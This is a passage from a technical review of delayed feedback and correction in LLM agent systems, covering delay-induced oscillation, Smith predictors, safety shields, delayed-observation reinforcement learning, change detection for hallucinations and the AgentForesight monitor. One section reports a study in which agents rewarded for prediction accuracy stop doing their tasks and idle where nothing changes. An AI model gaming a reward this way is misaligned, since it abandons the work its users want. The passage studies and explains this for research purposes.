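where W adds a fixed weight w at each chosen agent. These correctors pull an agent towards the truth instead of holding it there. Half of H is the expected total squared error in a system without delay, in which fresh random noise disturbs every agent all the time. Low values are therefore good.

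Each new corrector reduces H by less than it would have if added earlier. A classical theorem on choices with diminishing returns therefore guarantees that the one-at-a-time method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible reduction. On an artificial network of three fully connected groups of five agents, joined in a chain, eight correctors placed this way cut H from 9.1 to 2.3. Random placement did almost as well, reaching 2.5 on average, while choosing the best-connected agents reached 2.9.

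The guarantee applies only to H. A faulty agent that always pushes the same way is not fresh noise, and for a constant push of unknown direction, the expected squared error depends on a different quantity, the trace of the squared inverse. Itkin gives an example with six agents in which one pair of correctors has a lower H than another (2.38 against 2.44) but a higher squared error (1.67 against 1.64). The method also does not account for delay, so users would have to check separately that the resulting system is stable. Nobody has yet tried it with LLM agents.

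### Three tests of the model

The first test is a simulation without language models. In a network of ten agents with two correctors, Itkin replaced the proportional correction with one that levels off for large errors, then raised the verifier's strength in 40 equal increments. For delays of one, two and three steps, lasting swings first appeared at 1.017 times the predicted limit. The previous setting was 0.983 times the limit, so the onset lies between the two. This agreement is expected because the levelling-off barely affects small errors, and the behaviour of small errors determines whether a system settles.

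In the second test, three language-model agents answered eight numerical questions while a program suggested a new estimate to each agent. The suggestion was the agent's current estimate minus half of its error from an earlier round. The agents were told to follow the suggestion and their peers, and not to use outside knowledge. Itkin compared a lag of zero with a lag of five rounds, running every question three times. Each run consisted of the starting answers and 21 updates, for a total of 22 states. If the agents obeyed exactly, their errors at lag five would follow the warehouse table.

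The models did not follow their instructions exactly, but the swings still appeared. For Qwen3.6-35B, the standard deviation of the error over time (scaled separately for each question) was 0.055 at lag zero and 0.265 at lag five. In five of the six models, variability was higher at lag five on all eight questions, which for any one model would happen by chance once in 256 trials. In these five models, at least 96% of runs at lag five crossed from clearly above the truth to clearly below it, or the reverse, compared with at most 4% at lag zero. In the sixth model, Mistral-Nemo, 58% of runs crossed in this way at lag five, and the increase in variability was not statistically significant.

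Itkin calls this comparison exploratory, with good reason. The original plan was to analyse only runs in which the answers moved by more than a set amount. Under that filter, two of the five models have no runs left at lag zero, so no comparison is possible for them. The stored delay labels were also one too high, so the runs labelled 1 and 6 had lags of zero and five. But the main limitation is that the program imposed the correction law. The trial shows that language models can pass on a delayed correction when a program supplies one, but not whether they would correct themselves in this way after an ordinary verifier's report.

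For the third test, Itkin used factual questions and an LLM verifier that received a short passage of evidence. Early runs with 15 questions from each of two datasets gave no significant result and had an indexing fault that made two of the three delay settings identical to settings one step shorter or to each other. In September 2026 Itkin ran a larger study with 200 new questions from PsiloQA, whose evidence comes from Wikipedia, and 200 from TruthfulQA, which collects common misconceptions. Three agents discussed each question with four peers that gave fixed wrong answers. Itkin ran each question once with immediate verification and once with a five-round delay, which produced 800 trajectories of 48 states each.

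The outcome was the standard deviation of the share of wrong answers over the last 24 states. The agents declined to answer in about 27% of cases on PsiloQA and 12% on TruthfulQA, and these cases could not be scored as right or wrong. Itkin therefore calculated the lowest and highest average effects of the longer lag that were possible if each unscored answer counted as either right or wrong. The effect on the standard deviation lay between −0.211 and +0.213 on PsiloQA and between −0.142 and +0.134 on TruthfulQA. Both ranges include zero, so the study does not establish whether delay raised or lowered variability.

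A later analysis counted declining to answer as a separate outcome. The standard deviation of the share of wrong answers then rose by 0.003 on PsiloQA and 0.002 on TruthfulQA, and both 95% intervals included zero and stayed within 0.014 of it. This suggests that any change was small, but Itkin chose the measure after seeing earlier results, and a language model that had already been given aggregate results judged many of the answers. Agents declined to answer TruthfulQA questions 1.2 percentage points less often at the longer lag, the only difference whose interval excluded zero by a clear margin.

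An earlier abstract of *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* claimed that grounded factual answering eliminates the oscillation because truth acts as an "absorbing" boundary, but the revision drops this claim. The argument was that a factual error, unlike a surplus of boxes, cannot go below zero, so further correction changes nothing once the error reaches zero. This holds only while no new errors enter. Itkin now gives an example with a constant source of error and a one-step delay, in which the error keeps cycling through 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 even though it never goes below zero.

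### Self-correction by a single model

Other researchers use control theory to describe one model that revises its own answers. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control*, treat the model as both the controller and the system under control. Their account needs only two rates. The error correction rate, ECR, is the chance that a revision turns a wrong answer into a right one, and the error introduction rate, EIR, is the chance that it turns a right answer into a wrong one. If Acc is the share of right answers, one more round changes it by

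(1 − Acc) × ECR − Acc × EIR.

Another round therefore helps only if ECR/EIR is greater than Acc/(1 − Acc). A model that corrects 10% of its wrong answers and changes 2% of its right ones to wrong has a ratio of 5. At these rates, revision improves accuracy if the model starts at 70%, where the required ratio is 2.3, but reduces it if the model starts at 90%, where the required ratio is 9.

If the two rates stay constant, accuracy approaches ECR/(ECR + EIR), here 83%, from either side. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the path it takes:

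Acc(t) = U − αᵗ (U − Acc(0)),

where U is this final level and α = 1 − ECR − EIR. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) arrived at the same two rates independently of Liu and Meng, in experiments on other models.

Liu and Meng tested seven models on three sets of mathematical and reasoning questions. Self-correction lowered the accuracy of four, including GPT-5. Of the other three, o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6 and o4-mini stayed level. All three had error introduction rates below 0.5%. When GPT-4o-mini was told to verify its answer before changing it, its error introduction rate fell from 2% to zero, and its accuracy change went from a loss of 6.2 points to a gain of 0.2. This is better evidence than the comparison between models because only the prompt changed.

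Liu and Meng's "stability threshold" marks the point where another round of revision starts to lower accuracy on average. It differs from the ceiling on β, because accuracy settles on either side of the threshold. Accuracy can't swing ever more widely, since each revision responds to the current answer and accuracy must stay between 0 and 100%. Their model has no delay, so nothing in it corresponds to the six repeated corrections in the warehouse.

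*CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) turns the comparison with control theory into a working procedure. A detector estimates how serious an answer's errors are, giving a score from 0 to 1 based on the disagreement among five fresh solutions, the model's stated confidence in each step, and a check that each step follows from the one before. The program then requests a repair suited to the type of error. It stops when the score changes by less than 0.05 or after three rounds, and it goes back to the previous version if the score worsens by more than 0.1. If the answer returns to the one from two rounds earlier, the program picks the version with the best score.

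On 440 reasoning tasks, GPT-4 reached 79.8% accuracy with this procedure, compared with 58.4% without correction and 73.6% with the best alternative. The rate of "overshoot", meaning revisions that made the score clearly worse, was 8.2%, compared with 22.7% when the researchers merely asked the model to reconsider. Removing the part that decides when to stop raised overshoot to 17.5% and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, so much of the benefit comes from stopping revision at the right time.

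These figures probably overstate the method's performance. GPT-4 also wrote the tasks, most of which contain one planted error of a type the detector recognises, and the overshoot rate relies on the detector's own score. On MATH, a public set of mathematics problems, CyberCorrect beat the best alternative by 3.2 points. It also needed 14.7 model calls per task, compared with 6.2. Wu and colleagues state that they use control theory as a design vocabulary and do not prove anything about stability.

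CyberCorrect's detector receives no information from outside the model. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) found that self-correction worked well with reliable external feedback, but found no earlier work in which models successfully corrected themselves on general tasks using only feedback they were prompted to generate. External feedback is also the most likely to arrive late, so the two lines of theory cover different cases.

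### Whether real verification follows a linear law

The main objection to the delayed-correction model is that real verification may not remove a fixed fraction of an error. Removing a fixed fraction is plausible when an agent adjusts a quantity, such as an order, a budget or the number of servers in use. But a verifier that finds a factual claim wrong usually doesn't report how wrong it is. The agent then either replaces the claim or keeps it, so correcting half of the error has no obvious meaning.

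Agents may also fail to act on errors they have noticed. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) divides an agent's response to another agent's material into two linked decisions: whether to trust the material, and what to write given that judgement. A single gain combines the two, so an agent that detects every error but repairs only half would have the same average gain as one that detects half and repairs all the errors it detects, although the two agents would need different remedies.

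The gain may also vary from task to task. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* followed GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as they repaired their own programs over several rounds, and found that recovery depended overwhelmingly on the task. If an agent fixes easy faults at once and never fixes hard ones, an average gain of 0.5 doesn't describe how it handles either kind of fault.

Some errors never reach the correction loop. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) models this by dividing errors into those a verifier can detect and those it cannot. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, and the verifier can detect 70% of those errors. If each round removes half of the detectable errors, the total falls from 10% to 6.5% and then to 4.75%, but never below 3% unless the repairs also happen to fix some undetectable errors. This model is also linear and idealised, but it points to a different risk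 from Itkin's, which is that a steady error rate may mean only that the verifier cannot detect the errors that remain.

Itkin accepts the objection and says that answering it would require independently measuring where a real loop settles and how its next error depends on the present and delayed errors. A researcher could introduce known errors of several sizes into an agent's work, let an ordinary verifier report them after a set delay, and record what fraction of each error the agent removes. The linear law predicts that this fraction is the same for small and large errors and doesn't change from round to round. The delay must be at least one step, because with no delay the present error and the reported error are the same number and their effects can't be separated.

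The measured gain would then give a testable prediction. If a single agent removed 40% of each reported error (a gain of 0.4), its errors should die out at a delay of three steps, where the ceiling on the gain is 0.445, and grow at a delay of four, where the ceiling is 0.347. Near the limit, a full swing takes about 18 steps at a delay of four, so the runs would have to be much longer than the 22 states of the controller trial to tell growing swings from slowly fading ones.

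## Theory and trials: predicting the present from late observations

The purchasing agent that cut its order six times for one surplus had the information it needed to avoid the mistake. It had the age of its latest count, which was five days, and a record of every order it had placed since. In 1957 Otto Smith, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, described how a controller can use such a record. He wrote for industrial plants with "dead time", a delay before the effect of an action can be measured, as when a long pipe has a heater at one end and a thermometer at the other.

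### The Smith predictor

Smith's controller runs a simulation of the process alongside the real one. It takes the present value from the simulation and adds the latest known difference between reality and the simulation. In the warehouse, let c(t) be the correction on day t, meaning that day's order minus the usual 20 boxes. The simulated error m follows m(t+1) = m(t) + c(t). The newest count describes day t−δ, so the estimate of today's error is

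ê(t) = m(t) + [e(t−δ) − m(t−δ)].

Between day t−δ and day t, only the corrections changed the simulated stock. The estimate is therefore also

ê(t) = e(t−δ) + c(t−δ) + … + c(t−1).

This state-space form needs no running simulation. The agent adds the effect of every order placed since the last count to that count, which gives the estimate ê(t), and then applies the correction c(t) = −β ê(t). The calculation below uses the original surplus of 100 boxes, with β = 0.5 and δ = 5.

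| Day | Error in the latest count | Corrections not yet in the count | Estimate of today's error | New correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | −50 |
| 1 | 100 | −50 | 50 | −25 |
| 2 | 100 | −75 | 25 | −12.5 |
| 5 | 100 | −96.9 | 3.1 | −1.6 |
| 6 | 50 | −48.4 | 1.6 | −0.8 |

If every order has its assumed effect and sales are exactly 20 a day, ê(t) equals the true error. The rule then becomes e(t+1) = (1 − β) e(t), the same as with live counts. With β = 0.5, the error halves each day. The stability limit on β rises from 0.285 to 2.

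The method also works if the supplier refuses returns, as long as the agent adds up the orders it actually placed. An agent that wanted to order −30 boxes but ordered none has made a correction of −20, not −50. From the same start, the stock falls by 20 boxes a day until the surplus is 40, and then the surplus halves each day. Without prediction, the stock cycled forever between 110 and 385 boxes.

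Prediction doesn't make the counts arrive any sooner. If someone steals 50 boxes, the agent still learns of the loss five days later.

### Orders that have the wrong effect

Suppose each box of correction really changes the stock by g boxes, while the agent assumes one. If a faulty form submits every correction twice, g is 2, and if half of each correction goes missing, g is 0.5. The stock now follows

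e(t+1) = e(t) + g c(t).

Over the last δ days the corrections changed the true error by g times their sum, so their sum is [e(t) − e(t−δ)]/g. Putting this into the estimate gives

ê(t) = e(t−δ) + [e(t) − e(t−δ)]/g.

Since c(t) = −β ê(t), the error obeys

e(t+1) = (1 − β) e(t) − β(g − 1) e(t−δ),

and substituting e(t) = zᵗ produces the characteristic equation

z^(δ+1) − (1−β) z^δ + β(g−1) = 0.

When g is 1, the last term is zero and the delay drops out of the equation. Otherwise, the late count affects the stock with strength β(g − 1). The equation has the same form as that for a single pattern of error in Itkin's model, with a = 1 − β, so the same formulas give its limits. For β = 0.5 and δ = 5, lasting swings begin when β(g − 1) reaches 0.595, at g ≈ 2.19. When g is 0, corrections have no effect and the surplus remains.

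For β = 1.5, replacing z with −z gives the equation for β = 0.5, because δ is odd. The product β(g − 1) must again lie between −0.5 and 0.595, but the range for g is much narrower because β is larger.

| Correction gain β | Behaviour when g = 1 | Range of g in which errors die out, δ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Error halves each day | 0 to 2.19 |
| 1 | Error disappears in one day | 0 to 2 |
| 1.5 | Error changes sign and halves each day | 0.67 to 1.40 |

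A gain of 1.5 removes errors no faster than a gain of 0.5 and tolerates much less inaccuracy. Whatever the delay, errors die out whenever |1 − β| + β|g − 1| is below 1, so a loop with a gain of at most 1 is stable for any g between 0 and 2. By contrast, an agent that reacts to five-day-old counts without prediction needs g to be below 0.57 at β = 0.5.

The agent must also know the age of its count. Suppose it adds up five days of corrections, but the count is really six days old. One correction then drops out of the sum, and the characteristic equation becomes

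z^(δ+2) − (1−β) z^(δ+1) − βz + β = 0, with δ = 5.

At β = 0.5, all the equation's solutions have an absolute value below 1, so the stock still settles. At β = 1.5, one solution is near −1.28, so the error changes sign and grows by about 28% every day. A wrong date on an accurate count can therefore make a high-gain loop unstable on its own.

### Drift that the agent does not know about

Now suppose all orders work as assumed, but customers return two boxes a day and nobody records it. More generally, let w be an unseen daily addition to the stock, so that e(t+1) = e(t) + c(t) + w. The stock can settle only if each day's correction cancels the drift, which means c = −w. The rule c = −βê then requires an estimate of w/β. But the agent obtains its estimate by adding δ corrections of −w to the old count, so ê = e − δw. Combining the two expressions gives the lasting error:

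e = w(1/β + δ).

For w = 2 and β = 0.5, the actual surplus is 2 × (2 + 5) = 14 boxes, compared with 4 if the counts were immediate. The agent estimates a surplus of 4 in both cases. With late counts, this estimate is 10 boxes too low because the agent assumes that its last five corrections reduced the stock, when they only offset the returns.

The predictor can have a larger lasting error than a cautious agent that reacts to old counts. The cautious agent's lasting error is w/β, or 10 boxes at a gain of 0.2. The cautious agent takes longer to settle, but it doesn't subtract corrections that the drift has already cancelled.

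A supplier who packs 10% too many boxes causes both problems at once. This makes g 1.1, and the usual order of 20 brings two extra boxes a day. The lasting surplus is 14/1.1, or about 12.7 boxes, even though the loop is far from unstable.

The agent can find a steady drift by checking its old predictions. When the count for a past day arrives, it compares that count with the estimate it made on that day. If g is 1, the difference is exactly δw once the drift has lasted δ days. Here that is 10 boxes over five days, or two boxes a day. The agent can then order two boxes fewer and include the drift in later estimates, which removes the lasting error. A full measurement takes ten days from the first unrecorded return, because the drift takes five days to build up and the count takes another five to arrive. If sales also vary at random, the agent needs to average over a longer period.

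### Trials with simulated robots

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, using numerical rewards. In this field, researchers have tested prediction on neural networks that control simulated robots and game characters. These networks have to learn the effects of their actions, so the trials show how well prediction works when nobody supplies a correct model.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Signal Delay in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested delays on four simulated bodies that learn to walk or run. A standard algorithm's score, scaled to 100 without delay, fell to 40 with a fixed delay of one step and to 5 with a delay of four steps.

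The algorithm has an "actor", which chooses actions, and a "critic", which estimates how good a situation is. The critic is used only in training, so it can wait for late observations and learn from the true states. By itself, training the critic this way raised the average score at delays of four or more steps from 1 to 51. Giving the actor a list of its actions since the last observation raised it to 76. The researchers then tried giving the actor a prediction of the present state instead of the old observation and the list.

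| Delay in steps | Fixed delay, action list | Fixed delay, predicted state | Varying delay, action list | Varying delay, predicted state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78.0 | 92.2 | 81.6 | 88.6 |
| 8 | 85.0 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 71.0 |
| 12 | 64.7 | 73.0 | 65.5 | 58.1 |

Prediction scored higher on average under fixed delays (84 against 76) but lower under varying ones (73 against 77). The standard errors are 8 to 16 points, so most of these differences could be due to chance. In another test with many more observed quantities, the agent with the action list lost only about 20% at a delay of 12 steps, while the predicting agents lost much more. A likely reason is that a predictor has to reconstruct the whole observation, while an actor with the list can learn to use only what affects its next move.

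Prediction errors also build up when each predicted step starts from the one before. Karamzade, Kalsi and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Observations via World Models*. They used Dreamer, a system that learns a compressed description of the situation and a rule for how actions change it, together called a "world model". Some of their agents had only camera images, which do not show speed, so those agents faced both delay and partial observation. One version used the world model to predict the present situation step by step. Another gave the last known description and the actions taken since then to the actor, the part of the system that chooses actions.

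On a running task with images, both versions scored 872 at a delay of two steps. At 20 steps, the version that predicted the present scored 255 and the version with the list scored 500. A third version, trained without delay and then used to predict, fell from 799 to 119. But on a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, the predicting version scored higher at 20 steps, 264 against 133. Each score averages only three training runs, so neither approach is a safe general choice.

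No predictor can remove all uncertainty. The same paper gives an example with two states that require different actions, and a wrong action ends all future rewards. Suppose the world moves to either state with equal probability and future rewards lose 1% of their value per step. With a delay of one step, the best possible agent can earn only about 4% of what it could earn without delay. The action list doesn't help the agent predict the next state, which is random.

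### Random delays and several agents

When delays vary, the predictor has to combine observations that arrive out of order. In their 2025 paper on random delays, Karamzade and colleagues solve this by going back to the last moment before the first gap in the record. Their system then moves forward one step at a time, using the real observation where one has arrived and the world model's prediction where none has. When a missing observation arrives, the system repeats the calculation with it included.

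They tested this method on a simulated robot arm with camera images, in episodes of 50 steps and with delays of around 20 steps. With the method, the robot slid a plate successfully in 70% of episodes, while an agent that treated its latest image as current never succeeded. For reaching a target, the rates were 100% and 25%. Under short delays of up to five steps, however, the simpler agent did better at pressing a button, succeeding in 99% of episodes against 84%. A third agent, which stood still until new observations arrived, failed at two of the four tasks even under those short delays.

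The method is less thorough than tracking a full belief state. In most experiments, it followed a single possible state forward, and following more made no significant difference. It also needs correct time stamps and assumes that every observation eventually arrives. Like the rolled-forward world model, it can accumulate errors over long delays.

When there are several agents, different parts of one observation can have different ages. An agent may know its own position immediately but see one teammate as it was two steps ago and another as it was six steps ago. *Rainbow Delay Compensation* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces two predictors for this case. Flash reconstructs the whole present observation at once. Echo brings the observation forward one step at a time and stops updating each part once that part reaches the present.

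They tested both in small battles from the video game StarCraft II. The table gives the percentage of battles won by agents that had the same training aids and differed only in the predictor. Training covered delays of up to six steps.

| Delay in steps | 5 against 6: none | 5 against 6: Flash | 5 against 6: Echo | 6 against 8: none | 6 against 8: Flash | 6 against 8: Echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
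| 2 | 80.2 | 80.6 | 78.4 | 70.6 | 70.7 | 82.0 |
| 4 | 57.2 | 73.7 | 74.7 | 12.7 | 29.7 | 40.8 |
| 6 | 20.5 | 59.9 | 58.4 | 2.7 | 4.6 | 11.2 |
| 8 | 3.0 | 36.6 | 44.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.9 |

Agents trained without delay won 85% of the five-against-six battles when observations were live and none when they arrived two steps late. The predictors clearly helped in these battles but did not restore performance in harder ones at long delays. Echo's advantage over Flash appeared mainly in the harder battles and at the longest delay. Echo also took about five times as long to compute, 0.02 seconds against 0.004 in one test, which adds to the delay it is meant to correct.

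In the easiest battles, three against five, one version without a predictor won 88% at a delay of eight steps, while the best version of Echo won 80%. The version without a predictor began training on live observations and gradually switched to late ones, which was apparently enough for that task.

### Shields: acting safely without a best guess

A predictor acts on its estimate of the present state, which may be far from the true one. A safety shield sits between the agent and the environment, allows only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the late observation, and blocks or replaces any others.

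Suppose the shelf holds at most 300 boxes and customers want from 0 to 30 a day. The last count, five days old, was 180, and the agent has since ordered 110 boxes. If customers usually want 20 a day, the best estimate of today's stock is 190, and a predictor with β = 0.5 would order 25. But the true stock could be from 140 to 290. To rule out an overflow even if nobody buys anything today, the shield must limit the order to 10 boxes. With a live count of 190, the limit would be 110.

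The restrictions grow with the delay. If the count were ten days old, the next morning's stock could fall anywhere within a range of 330 boxes. Since the shelf holds only 300, every order would risk an overflow or a shortage.

The doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) extends shields to delayed observations and tests them in a grid world and a driving simulator. Such shields suit systems with firm limits, such as a car that must not hit a pedestrian. They still need a model, but it can be much rougher than the one a predictor needs. The warehouse shield needs only the largest and smallest possible daily sales, but its guarantee fails if a customer returns 40 boxes one day.

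### Prediction when the model is a language model

In the simplest design, a program surrounding the LLM agent would make the prediction for it. The program would record the orders placed since the last count, add them up and put the estimate in the prompt next to the dated count. This would suit any task in which each action has a known numerical effect, such as managing a budget or the number of servers in use.

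For most office work, nobody has such a formula. When an agent reassigns a laptop or closes a customer's complaint, the language model itself may be the only available model of the consequences. The values of g and w are then unknown and can change from one action to the next. If an order times out but still reaches the supplier, it is missing from the agent's list. The hidden workflows in the company database that Gupta and colleagues built are a form of unseen drift, because they change records without any action that the agent would list.

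Errors in text may also accumulate differently from errors in a count. If a sales prediction is wrong by three boxes, the stock estimate is still useful, but if a model wrongly infers that an employee has lost a security clearance, its later predictions about that employee's equipment may all be wrong.

Checking old predictions against late observations would still be useful. The agent's program could store each prediction with its date, keep it apart from confirmed facts as Qu's planning system does, and compare it with the observation when that arrives. Frequent mismatches after one type of action would suggest that the model is wrong about that action's effect.

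None of the reinforcement-learning trials used a language model, so none tested a Smith-type predictor with an LLM agent. Itkin's experiment with numerical questions would be easy to adapt for such a test. In that experiment, a program told each model to remove half of its error from five rounds earlier. The program could first adjust that error for the corrections made since then, which should stop the swings if the models follow the instruction. A harder version would give some agents the adjusted error and others only the old error and the list of corrections. Comparing the groups would show whether language models can compensate for the delay themselves.

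### Rewarding an agent for accurate predictions

Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, found that rewarding an LLM agent for prediction during training can destroy its ability to do the task. Such a reward may seem sensible if prediction is useful, and it also provides feedback at every step of a task that otherwise ends with a single success or failure.

Wang trained Qwen3 models of three sizes, mainly on the household tasks in ALFWorld. At each step, the model predicted a few features of its next observation, such as its location, and a program checked the prediction. The model received a reward of 0.1 times the change in accuracy since the previous step. These rewards could total at most 0.1 over a whole task, while completing the task earned 10.

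The training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task. It scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all fail and receive prediction rewards of 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. Their scores are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, and would be the same if the prediction rewards were ten times smaller. So when all attempts fail, even a tiny prediction reward influences training as strongly as a task reward would. Wang's software applied the calculation to individual steps, which allowed even larger scores.

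An agent can make its predictions more accurate by staying in places where little changes. It then completes fewer tasks, so more groups contain only failures, and prediction has even more influence. In the warehouse, an agent with this incentive could stop ordering and correctly predict an empty shelf every day. The paper's title refers to an old puzzle about why a creature that avoids surprise does not stay in a dark room.

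Success in ALFWorld fell to zero for all three model sizes, after 30 training steps for the smallest, 85 for the middle one and 65 for the largest. By the end, every prediction was correct and the agents used up all 50 permitted moves without finishing. Reducing the prediction reward tenfold did not prevent the collapse, but removing only the division by the standard deviation did. With that change, the middle-sized model succeeded in 51.6% of tasks, compared with 52.6% under the same method without a prediction reward, so the reward still brought no measurable benefit.

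Wang also trained the model to write the correct predictions as ordinary text, without a reward for accuracy. The middle-sized model averaged 61% success over three runs, compared with usually about 50% without this training. But models trained on shuffled or random answers averaged 66%, so knowledge of the environment probably did not cause the gain. The largest model, when trained on correct predictions, ended at zero success in two of three runs and reached 85% in the third.

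This is a preprint by one independent researcher, and many of its comparisons rest on a single training run. The collapse is better supported, because it occurred in all eleven runs that kept the reward and the usual division, and the tests that removed one ingredient at a time are consistent with the explanation. The finding concerns how an agent learns, so it isn't evidence against using a prediction when choosing an action. It is a reason to train the predictor separately, as Fu and colleagues did with Flash and Echo. Their predictors learned from the difference between predicted and true observations, while the agents' rewards came only from the task, so an agent could not increase its reward by making its surroundings easier to predict.

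## Detection: how soon an error can be noticed and whether a warning helps

A predictor that updates an old count can't detect that the supplier has started packing its cartons differently. Someone has to notice that change from evidence that may be ambiguous. Suppose a quick check flags 10% of good orders and 50% of faulty ones, and after a certain day every order is faulty. An alarm that sounded at the first flag would interrupt one good order in ten, while an alarm that waited for ten flags in a row would hardly ever sound. Quickest change detection, a theory that grew out of factory inspection in the 1950s, shows how to sound an alarm as soon as possible after a change while keeping false alarms below a chosen rate.

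### Adding up weak evidence

The standard method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running score S and updates it after every new result x:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + ln[p₁(x)/p₀(x)]).

Here p₀(x) is the probability of result x without the fault, and p₁(x) is its probability after the fault begins. The alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold h. A flag is five times as likely for a faulty order as for a good one, so it adds ln 5, or 1.61, to S. A clean result lowers S by 0.59. The evidence could also come from a judge model or the agent's own confidence ratings, as long as someone has measured the two probabilities.

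While the orders are good, the evidence averages −0.37 per order, but the reset keeps the score near zero. Without the reset to zero, the score would fall to about −37 after 100 good orders, and it would then take about 70 faulty orders to bring it back up to zero.

Once the fault begins, the score rises by an average of 0.51 per order. This average is the information gained per step, measured in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A threshold of h keeps false alarms to about one in eʰ steps or fewer, so a limit of one in 1,000 requires h = ln 1,000, or 6.9. With information of about 0.5 nats per step, the detection delay is roughly

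h / information per step = 6.9 / 0.5 ≈ 14 steps.

If flags and clean results alternated, the alarm would sound at the thirteenth faulty order. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no method can have a much shorter delay when false alarms are rare. The table gives the approximate delay in steps for other cases.

| Information per step | One false alarm in 100 steps | One in 1,000 | One in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
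| 0.05 nats | 92 | 138 | 184 |
| 0.5 nats | 9 | 14 | 18 |
| 3.5 nats | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

Reducing false alarms always delays detection, but only modestly, and far less than weak evidence does. At 0.5 nats of evidence per step, making false alarms ten times rarer adds fewer than five steps.

Any delay in receiving the evidence adds to the time needed to generate it. If check results arrive five days late, the alarm in a warehouse with one order a day comes after 14 + 5 = 19 days. The earlier agent with 40 orders a day generates enough evidence in about a third of a day, but the results still take five days to arrive. A better detector could save this agent at most that third of a day, so a faster log would help it much more.

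CUSUM also needs an error that lasts. If 5% of orders go wrong at random, as in the earlier example, there is no change to detect, and only checking each order can find the faulty ones.

### Hallucinations, token by token

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the theory to hallucinations, defined here as passages that the source text doesn't support. The data came from RAGTruth, a collection of model-written texts in which human annotators marked hallucinations token by token (a token is a word or part of one). The test set had 2,700 texts, 943 of them with at least one hallucination. A hallucination starts after about 0.4% of supported tokens, but each hallucinated token has a 91% chance of being followed by another. The average hallucination is therefore about 11 tokens long, which gives CUSUM a lasting change to detect.

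The detectors used 33 numbers for each token, including its probability under the model that wrote it and how well the source supported the text. Itkin estimated that a hallucinated token supplies 3.5 nats of information. By that estimate, the shortest possible average delay at a false-alarm rate of 1% per token is ln 100 / 3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The best detector used CUSUM to add up the scores from a recurrent neural network, which reads the tokens in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones.

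| Detector | Average delay when it caught the hallucination | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, each token separately | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear, each token separately | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

About two-thirds of the improvement from 30.8 to 11.5 tokens came from scoring each token better. Adding up the evidence saved only 4.5 tokens.

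These delays exclude the hallucinations that the detectors missed, and the fastest detector missed the most. When Itkin counted every miss as the longest possible delay, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens. Some detections may also be luck, because a detector that averages one false alarm per 100 tokens will often raise one in a text of about 120 tokens. Even a correct alarm after 11.5 tokens usually comes after the hallucinated passage has ended.

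The best delay is about nine times the theoretical floor. Itkin attributes most of this gap to the network's score, which captures only 0.78 of the 3.5 nats. This shortfall would raise the expected delay to 5.9 tokens. The remaining factor of two arises because neighbouring scores are strongly correlated, which the simple formula doesn't account for. Adding features or changing the training objective didn't close the gap. The floor is probably too low, since neighbouring tokens share some of the same information.

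The result may not carry over to errors in actions, which often leave weaker evidence. If a tool returns a success message for 99% of good orders and 90% of faulty ones, each faulty order supplies only 0.14 nats of evidence on average. CUSUM would then need about 48 faulty orders to detect the problem, at a false alarm rate of one in 1,000. If a hidden workflow changes a record and leaves no trace in the agent's log, CUSUM has no evidence from which to detect the error. Delay also does more harm when the errors are in actions, because 11 purchase orders commit money, whereas a program can delete 11 tokens before anyone reads them.

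### Auditing actions during a run

In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that checks the actions of a team of LLM agents. After each step, it either lets the run continue or raises an alarm that identifies the faulty step and the agent responsible. It tries to detect the "decisive error", the earliest step whose correction would have turned a failed run into a successful one.

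The researchers collected about 2,300 runs on mathematics, coding and research tasks. They made some of the failed runs by inserting an error into a successful run, so they knew where the error was. For runs that had failed naturally, several LLM judges had to agree on where the error was. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these runs, holding back 15% for testing.

| Measure | AgentForesight | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best general model |
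|---|---|---|
| Score for naming the exact step (F1, out of 100) | 66.4 | 46.6 |
| Average distance from the true step | 0.59 steps | 1.77 steps |
| Faulty runs with the exact step named | 59.5% | 54.0% |
| Sound runs with a false alarm | 2.4% | 43.2% |

Most of AgentForesight's advantage over DeepSeek comes from raising fewer false alarms. Out of 80 runs without errors, AgentForesight would interrupt about two and DeepSeek about 35. AgentForesight's lead in F1 score was smallest on the research tasks (48.7 against 41.8), which involve the most tool use. At step 3 of one research task, a search agent returned the town of Horwich instead of Bolton. AgentForesight placed the error at step 5, and DeepSeek never raised an alarm.

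On Who&When, a separate collection of failed runs, AgentForesight identified the right step in 57.7% of runs, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. These percentages match 15 of 26 runs and 16 of 42, so Zhang and colleagues probably scored the two systems on different numbers of runs, which makes AgentForesight's lead uncertain. They also didn't test whether acting on the alarms saved any runs.

### What a high AUROC can hide

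Studies of failure prediction usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the predictor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful run, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

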